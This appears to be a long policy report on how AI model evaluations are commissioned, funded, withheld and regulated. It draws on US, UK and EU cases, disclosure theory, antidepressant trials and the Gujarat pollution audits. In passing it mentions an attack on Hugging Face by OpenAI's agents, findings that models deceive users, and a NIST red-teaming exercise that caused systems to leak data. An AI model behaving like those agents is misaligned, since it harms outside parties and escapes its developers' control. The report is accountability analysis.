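On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources.

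The directive reportedly followed growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. There was also a dispute over who should do the testing. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

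In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd objected to the pause and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports helped other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He also supported the NSA's involvement, so he was objecting to the loss of public research rather than to all secrecy.

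The pause was not complete, since CAISI and AISI published a joint study of Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, on 23 July. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, so businesses could read an assessment before the weights were due. According to AISI's summary of the joint study, Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models, which suited the administration's message about American leadership.

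Outside partners could still publish work they had done with the centre, which is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a 600-question test of chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm. Scale AI, which developed it, tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. This research was useful, but a company's benchmark does not replace the government's own judgement of a new model.

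By 8 November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the administration might alter or soften findings to please the AI industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for moving the centre's leaders closer, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

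### The unpublished White House framework

The June order also required a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Officials finished it around the start of August and discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details.

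The framework was expected to govern access for up to 30 days before release and to include rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. It would cover many of the same questions as a private evaluator's contract. But outsiders could not read the terms and did not know which "trusted partners" would get early access or whether foreign governments could be among them.

There is a reasonable security case for keeping some of this secret. Detailed results could show attackers what a new model can do before defenders have fixed the vulnerabilities it can find. Published test questions can also end up in training data, so a later model may score well because it was trained on the answers. The order makes the tests of hacking ability classified.

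These reasons apply to test questions and dangerous results, but they are less convincing for the rules on which models qualify for review, what companies must provide and who can see the findings. The government could publish those rules without revealing any classified tests. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether the administration wanted secrecy for security reasons or to avoid comments from outside experts.

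Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". In September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish its AI framework. They included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as the consumer groups Free Press and Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

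The groups were all concerned about democratic accountability and public trust. They also argued that secrecy could strengthen the largest AI companies, because developers of open-source models would not know what the government expected. This argument fits both free-market worries about competition and progressive worries about corporate power. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it.

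Even if the government published the rules, it could withhold the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results or even say who had taken part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The public therefore knew that a review had happened, but not what officials found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

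Amos Toh of the Brennan Center raised a different objection, arguing to the AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Security concerns can justify classifying a hacking test, but they would hardly justify classifying a test of whether a model discriminates against job applicants.

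### Why did Anthropic withhold a model from Britain?

Anthropic had previously given the British institute unusually good access. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the US to receive the original Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June a minister said in the House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the institute had tested both Mythos and Fable before release.

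For Mythos 5.1, released to approved partners on 1 September, Anthropic declined to give the institute early access. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave Parliament the same explanation. It does not explain why Anthropic had excluded a foreign government institute that had tested its earlier models.

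Pressure from the US government is a plausible reason. Later in September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A US official said the government wanted time to secure American systems first, and called this its policy for "every new frontier model". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies released on 22 September.

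ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* found no confirmed reason for Anthropic's decision, so it does not prove that the US government made Anthropic withhold the model. OpenAI had let the UK institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, although the American review could have come first. The article also cited British officials' concern about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

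Anthropic was still open to other outside scrutiny. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the company promised METR wide-ranging access on 9 September. METR is American, so both decisions would fit a policy of keeping the most capable models within the US.

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* gave the counterargument that one withheld model could be an isolated decision. Politico's report made that explanation less likely. But by 11 October the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

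Narayan, the British AI minister, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he warned that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent its access was. The reversal let the institute test American models again, but its access still depended on the companies and, in practice, on Washington.

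### A US study that never appeared

In October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a two-day exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Researchers tried to cause failures in a tool for generating video avatars, a security system, a platform for developing AI models and Meta's Llama model. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as by giving false information or revealing private data.

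NIST finished a report near the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) describes it as one of several AI documents withheld because they might conflict with the new administration's policies. Some participants suspected political reasons, including a move away from work associated with diversity. Others thought officials wanted to focus on weapons and improve relations with technology companies. These accounts make a political motive plausible, but they come mostly from participants who did not make the decision.

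The study had also tested NIST's own guidance on the risks of generative AI, and participants found some of its risk categories too unclear to use. Staff from the four companies took part, so they could learn directly about the faults in their systems. Other developers lost the chance to learn from those faults, and organisations using the guidance were not warned about its weaknesses.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed that several agencies, including NIST, organise an event to test AI systems for security flaws and other problems. The government evidently still saw value in such tests, though it had not published the results of the similar exercise it had already run.

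### Face recognition and the police

British police can search millions of custody photographs for a face that resembles a suspect's. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns possible matches above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but can also remove correct ones.

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the facial recognition software used with the Police National Database. In December 2025 The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police leaders had learned in September 2024 that the software was biased. It was more likely to suggest false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias.

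It reversed that decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The forces had a real operational concern, but some of the lost leads would have pointed to innocent people, and those figures do not show how many were correct.

The Home Office published a laboratory report on the software in December 2025, more than a year after police leaders learned of the problem. At one lower threshold, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests. Meanwhile, police had gone back to a setting they knew was more likely to misidentify people from some groups, and the people affected had no way of knowing.

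## Why do sponsors withhold results, and does it matter who pays?

A sponsor can hide a bad result more easily if outsiders do not know a test took place. For instance, the people whom the British police's software was more likely to misidentify had no reason to ask for a test report they had never heard of. Economists explained in the 1980s why it matters so much whether outsiders know about a test.

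### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers cannot gain by hiding what they know about their products. Suppose a safety test scores AI models from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and customers know that each developer has a score. A developer can publish its true score or withhold it, but it cannot lie.

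If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume that each model was average and value it at 50. A developer with a score of 80 would gain by publishing, and so would everyone else above 50. Customers would then know that the silent developers had scored between 0 and 50, and would lower their estimate to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 would now publish too, which would lower the estimate to 12.5. This would continue until silence implied a score of 0 and nearly everyone had published without any law requiring it.

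Real markets often fail to meet the conditions: publishing costs nothing, customers agree on which results are good, and customers are suspicious enough of silence. Suppose publishing a report would also reveal trade secrets, a loss to the developer equal to 10 points. If developers with scores below *t* stay silent, customers value their models at *t*/2. A developer scoring *t* is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when *t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20. Every developer below 20 would stay silent, even though customers know that all of them have scores. A genuine commercial reason for secrecy can therefore also keep bad results hidden.

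### When silence works

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye examined what happens when customers cannot tell whether a company has a result to disclose. A developer that never tested its model cannot prove that it didn't, so a developer with a bad score can pretend that it never tested either.

Let *p* be the chance that a developer has a score, and suppose that developers hide scores below a threshold *t*. Developers with no score make up 1 − *p* of the total. If their models are no better or worse than the others, they average 50. Developers hiding a low score make up *p* × *t*/100 of the total, and their models average *t*/2. Customers cannot tell these developers apart, so they value every silent developer's model at the weighted average:

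[(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*t*/100)]

Developers publish any score above this value and hide any score below it, so the value must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 200(1 − *p*)*t* − 10,000(1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is:

*t* = 100 × √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*))

If *p* is 0.5, *t* is about 41.4. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 have no score but would average 50 if tested. Another 207 or so have scores below 41.4, averaging 20.7, and stay silent. The average for all 707 silent developers is about 41.4, which matches the threshold.

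| Chance that a developer has a score | Scores it would hide | Share of silent developers hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 49 | 5% |
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 9 | 90% |

In this model, a developer can hide almost a quarter of all possible scores even when customers are 90% sure that a test took place. Customers mark down every silent developer, including those that have no result, but not by enough to stop others from hiding low scores.

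A public register could remove doubt about whether a test took place. If the developer or evaluator recorded each test before it began, customers would know that a result was due and would again assume the worst if none appeared. The entry could name the model, the evaluator, the subject and the expected date without revealing dangerous details. It would have to come before the result, because otherwise developers could register only the tests that went well.

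A company could withdraw from METR's Frontier Risk Report exercise without the public noticing, whereas Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review of Anthropic's risk report was under way.

Even with a register, a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to commission the test, or have its own staff run it privately. A developer can also publish a result with a misleading summary. Both problems have arisen in medicine, where researchers have measured how much was withheld.

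### The antidepressant trials that doctors did not see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long kept something close to a register of drug trials. A drug company must tell the FDA about every trial it intends to use to support an application for approval, choose its methods of analysis in advance, and later submit the results, including the raw data. Doctors, however, mostly learned about trials from medical journals.

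*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA's files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched databases and contacted the manufacturers to find a journal article about each trial, then checked whether the article agreed with the FDA's judgement.

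| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed | Article made the result look positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Someone who read every article would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was also 32% larger in the journals (0.41 standard deviations) than in the FDA's files (0.31). All 12 drugs looked better in the journals, by 11% to 69%.

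Missing articles caused only part of the distortion. In 11 articles, the researchers had found no significant effect on their planned main outcome but presented another, positive result as if it were the main one. Nine of those articles left out the planned outcome. Evolv's public report had a similar effect because it left out the score for large knives.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had not submitted unfavourable papers or journals had rejected them. Trial size does not explain the pattern, since the published and unpublished trials had almost the same number of patients. The switched outcomes are harder to blame on journals, which normally receive a paper after its authors have chosen what to emphasise.

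The FDA knew about the trials, but that did little for doctors. For the eight older drugs, the researchers had to rely on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. A register that few people can easily read gives companies little reason to publish bad results.

Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. In the first study, journals had accurately reported only 3 of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive. In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring trials to be publicly registered. This may have helped, but comparing older and newer drugs cannot prove that it did.

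### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Publishing every report would not help if evaluators skewed their findings to please the company paying them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether paying and supervising auditors differently would make them more honest.

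Starting in 1996, Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

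The trial covered 473 factories in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning the factory, usually within a couple of weeks.
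- In the second year, auditors earned between about $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Towards the end, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. For 73% of the factories, the auditors had reported readings just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

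| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Auditors' false reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the trial. It is encouraging that the same firms became more truthful when their incentives changed, though the gap between 39% and 14% shows that they were still not completely honest.

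The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories released cleaner waste water. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall was 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the strongest reason to act.

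Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy started to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that this change had its own effect. But it applied to every auditor in the new system at the same time, so that comparison was not randomised. They also doubted that some changes would work alone. Central payment, for example, would do little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

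### What carries over to AI

AI developers choose their evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system, and can decline to rehire them. An evaluator with a reputation for harsh reports may therefore get less work. Gujarat's strict rules on certification and rotation did not overcome this incentive to be lenient, so similar rules probably would not be enough for AI.

Dishonesty on the scale found in Gujarat is unlikely in AI evaluation. In Gujarat's competitive audit market, some auditors sold favourable reports for less than the cost of taking the measurements. There is no comparable evidence that the main AI evaluators invent their results, and several publish detailed criticism. Bias is more likely to affect which questions they ask, how they word their conclusions and which deletions they accept, and repeat measurements would catch little of it.

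Repeat testing would also be harder for AI models. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets by the same methods, whereas results for an AI model depend on the prompts, software and computing budget, and the developer may change the model between tests. A second evaluator could still repeat a random fifth of the automated tests on a saved copy of the model. That expense would be reasonable when a result determines whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but repeating a study in which experts spend weeks working with the model would be much less practical.

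The difficulty with random assignment is that evaluators specialise. A draw among all of them might send a hacking expert to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses. Each draw would have to be limited to evaluators qualified in the subject, and for some subjects there may be only one or two. Random assignment would become more useful if the field grew.

The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that punished factories. About 10% of the factories had their electricity or water cut off at least once in the year before the trial. Without a comparable penalty, more truthful reports about AI would give developers less reason to change their models than the factories had to cut pollution.

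The antidepressant study is a closer match for the way developers select results, but nobody could currently repeat it for AI. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished trials because the FDA had a list of trials with methods chosen in advance. Outsiders have no such list of AI evaluations, so they cannot count the unreported ones.

Developers may also have more mixed motives than drug companies. A company selling an antidepressant wants its trials to show a large effect. A company selling an AI model may want customers to know that it is excellent at finding software flaws, but not want governments to treat it as a dangerous hacking tool. The theory therefore does not clearly predict whether the developer will publish a high score on this skill. The incentive to withhold results is clearer when they have no selling point, such as findings that a model deceives its users or that a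 safeguard fails.

### Who pays AI evaluators?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the study of system cards that found most evaluations to be internal, is the best available source on who pays for them. A small group of philanthropies, companies and governments funded the external evaluations, with the same funders appearing more often than chance would explain.

The map includes only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss others, and it cannot show that any funder influenced a result. Concentrated funding is still a risk, because a few donors' views about which dangers matter could determine what evaluators look for. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

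### Anthropic's choice of Faculty

Anthropic chose a paid evaluator for the industry's first embedded evaluation partnership. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 18 September 2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Its staff would test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. With access comparable to an Anthropic employee's, they could watch models develop during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

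In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it was forming a joint business group with Accenture to help large organisations use AI, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture therefore has a stake in customers' confidence in Claude, which Faculty evaluates. A serious safety finding could make Claude harder to sell, including to Accenture's own clients.

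NPR found that neither company acknowledged this possible conflict in its press release about the evaluation work. Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked in a public letter for embedded evaluators without "other significant commercial business" with AI companies, a condition Accenture would not meet.

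Research on credit ratings suggests that other business with a sponsor, as well as the evaluation fee, could influence an evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. The study didn't directly test consulting firms that evaluate AI, but the incentive is similar.

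There are good arguments for Accenture. Anthropic pointed to Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice, which a small research group may lack. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing one partner, and it can hire many more people than most nonprofits. Separate teams and managers could further reduce the conflict of interest. But Accenture's size does little to protect the evaluators' independence if the managers who oversee them are also responsible for sales of Claude.

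The Straits Times reports that Anthropic decided to fund the work directly because it was urgent, but thought that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". An earlier proposal in Tech Policy Press, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, called on the leading AI companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It cited the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about financially dependent oversight, and described charitable funding for AI assessments as unpredictable and too small.

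A common fund would pay evaluators centrally, as the Gujarat trial did, so an evaluator would no longer lose its fee if one company disliked a report. The companies might still influence the fund together, especially if they chose its managers or could stop contributing. If each developer still selected its own evaluator, evaluators would also still have the incentive that Duflo and colleagues used random assignment to remove.

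### METR's refusal of fees

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying mainly on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of the leading ones make or direct. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

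METR's rule on donations from AI company employees used to be looser. In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes, METR's chief executive, said it would consider gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule removes a fairly weak tie, since a junior employee giving their own money has little power over whether METR keeps its access.

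METR's independence is expensive because, as Barnes explained, it has to compete with AI companies, whose salaries are soaring, for researchers who can follow increasingly technical safety arguments. METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. Other evaluators probably couldn't raise money this way, with few exceptions, because the number of donors willing to give on that scale is limited.

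METR accepts free use of AI models for its evaluations, research and engineering, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. It discloses this help and does not count it as funding, though an evaluator with a smaller budget could not easily pay for the same access.

NPR also reported METR's disclosures that it worked from a shared research centre that hosted some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was among those who questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such links are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR now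 has a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

### How can an unpaid evaluator be biased?

An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose access to unreleased models, confidential records and staff. METR acknowledged the resulting incentive in a disclosure quoted by NPR, saying that its work with non-public models and its free computing encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

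This incentive can affect even an evaluator who cares only about informing the public. Suppose private access to one developer allows an evaluator to publish ten useful reports a year, and including a harsh but debatable paragraph in one of them would raise the chance of losing access for the next year from 5% to 15%. The expected loss is 10% of ten reports, or one report. The evaluator might reasonably decide that the paragraph is worth less than a report and leave it out. If it did this every time, all its reports would be a little too mild, and readers couldn't tell by how much.

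Evaluators may soften their findings even if the developer never threatens them, because it can invite a different evaluator next time and give no reason or cite a tight schedule. Developers' choices may also bias the field even if no evaluator softens its findings. If developers keep inviting the evaluators they find easiest to work with, those evaluators will gain experience and a public record, while more critical ones will have less to show donors.

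Duflo and colleagues mention research suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. This could be a particular problem for embedded evaluators, who work beside a company's employees for months. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, because auditors there became much more truthful under different incentives, but they visited each factory for only about three days a year.

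There is some direct evidence that dependence on access affects METR's work, since METR linked its caution with the Frontier Risk Report to its need for good relationships. But METR has published conclusions that companies would not have welcomed, such as its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR works with several developers, so losing one would not end its research. Its reputation with donors and the public also gives it a reason to be frank.

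The table shows that changing who pays does not by itself remove a developer's control over access.

| Who pays | Example | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Faculty at Anthropic | The developer, by ending payment or access |
| Donors | METR | The donors, or the developer by ending access |
| A government | UK AI Security Institute | The government, or the developer where access is voluntary |
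| A common fund | Proposed AI Assessment Fund | The fund, or the developer where access is voluntary |

Refusing payment is still worthwhile, because it removes one means of pressure and makes it harder to dismiss a reassuring report as something the developer bought. Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is harder to remove. In Gujarat, each factory had to use the auditor that the researchers assigned to it. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power", and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

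## What does the law require developers to disclose or do?

Most laws on advanced AI make developers publish documents but leave them to decide whether outsiders test their models. No US state requires these developers to have an outside audit, although Illinois will from 2028. The promises that six companies made at the White House in September 2026 are not law. The European Union asks for more, but through a voluntary code with exceptions. New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since 2023, so researchers have had time to check whether employers comply.

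| Law | Outside check required? | What must the company publish? | Must it answer the findings? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | No | Summary of its risk assessments and results | No | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force | Yes for companies that signed the code, with two exceptions | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | No fixed reply, but regulators can demand changes | European Commission |
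| New York City Local Law 144, in force | Yes, every year | Summary of the audit | No | City consumer protection department |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Much the same as in California | No | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year | Summary and redacted audit report | No | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Yes | Summary and redacted report | Yes, within 14 days for the largest developers | US and state attorneys general |

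### California makes companies keep their own promises

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires such a company to publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. A company could probably comply by writing that it consults outsiders when it sees fit.

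When the company releases a model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Suppose an outside biology evaluator finds that a model can coach a novice through growing a virus. If the test was part of the assessment the framework calls for, the summary should cover the result, but a sentence in the system card might be enough. The company does not have to publish the evaluator's report or say what it did about the finding.

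The strongest part of the law is the duty to comply with the framework, which makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable. If a company writes that outsiders will test every new model for biological risk and then skips a test, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025). The drawback is that a company that promises less has fewer obligations to enforce, and SaferAI's researchers had already found most frameworks vague before the law took effect.

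An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. According to a California State Assembly analysis, this requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final amendments removed the audits, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature.

A company may redact the documents it publishes to comply with the law in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules apply only to the company's own documents and do not give outside evaluators a right to publish anything.

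Findings about models that developers use internally may never reach the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from this internal use, by default every three months. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that these summaries and the companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

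The duty to report incidents is also narrow. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk arising outside an evaluation. OpenAI's disclosures about the attack were therefore voluntary under that law.

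### New York follows California, Illinois adds an audit

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same provisions on third parties as California's law, but it requires companies to describe their practices "in detail". The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

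The more important difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could perhaps make companies disclose more about third-party findings without a new law, though the Act does not require it to do so.

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill from before the governor signed it, sets out how an audit would work.

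The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, which include following its own framework. The audit report must describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may forbid notes or copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

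Illinois prohibits some of the conflicts of interest common in private auditing. A developer cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether "financial interest" would cover a business partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture. The developer still chooses its auditor and can switch to another the next year, as Gujarat's factories could under the old system.

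Sources differ on whether Illinois officials will see the complete report. Under the engrossed bill, they would receive a redacted copy, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the state receiving full reports. Without the full text, officials would struggle to tell whether a company had used redactions to hide an awkward finding.

The audit provisions do not require the developer to respond to the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can fine a company that breaks its framework, up to the same maximums as in New York. But a company could ignore an auditor who recommended a stricter framework every year without breaking its existing framework.

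### Europe's two exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act does not require developers to use an outside evaluator.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice adds that duty for companies that sign it. They must have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, unless one of two exceptions applies:

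- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment.
- The company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Companies initially decide for themselves whether either exception applies. The second, for companies that find no suitable evaluator, is reasonable in a field with so few of them, but a company might also attract no suitable applicants because it offered poor access or restrictive publication terms. The main check is the report that a company must send the EU's AI Office on each model. It must include any available reports by outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or explain why an exception applied. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary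 to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out sensitive commercial information.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission can also have independent experts evaluate a model, and it can require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An outside evaluator's finding could therefore lead to binding action in Europe, but the developer has no deadline for responding to the evaluator.

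### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

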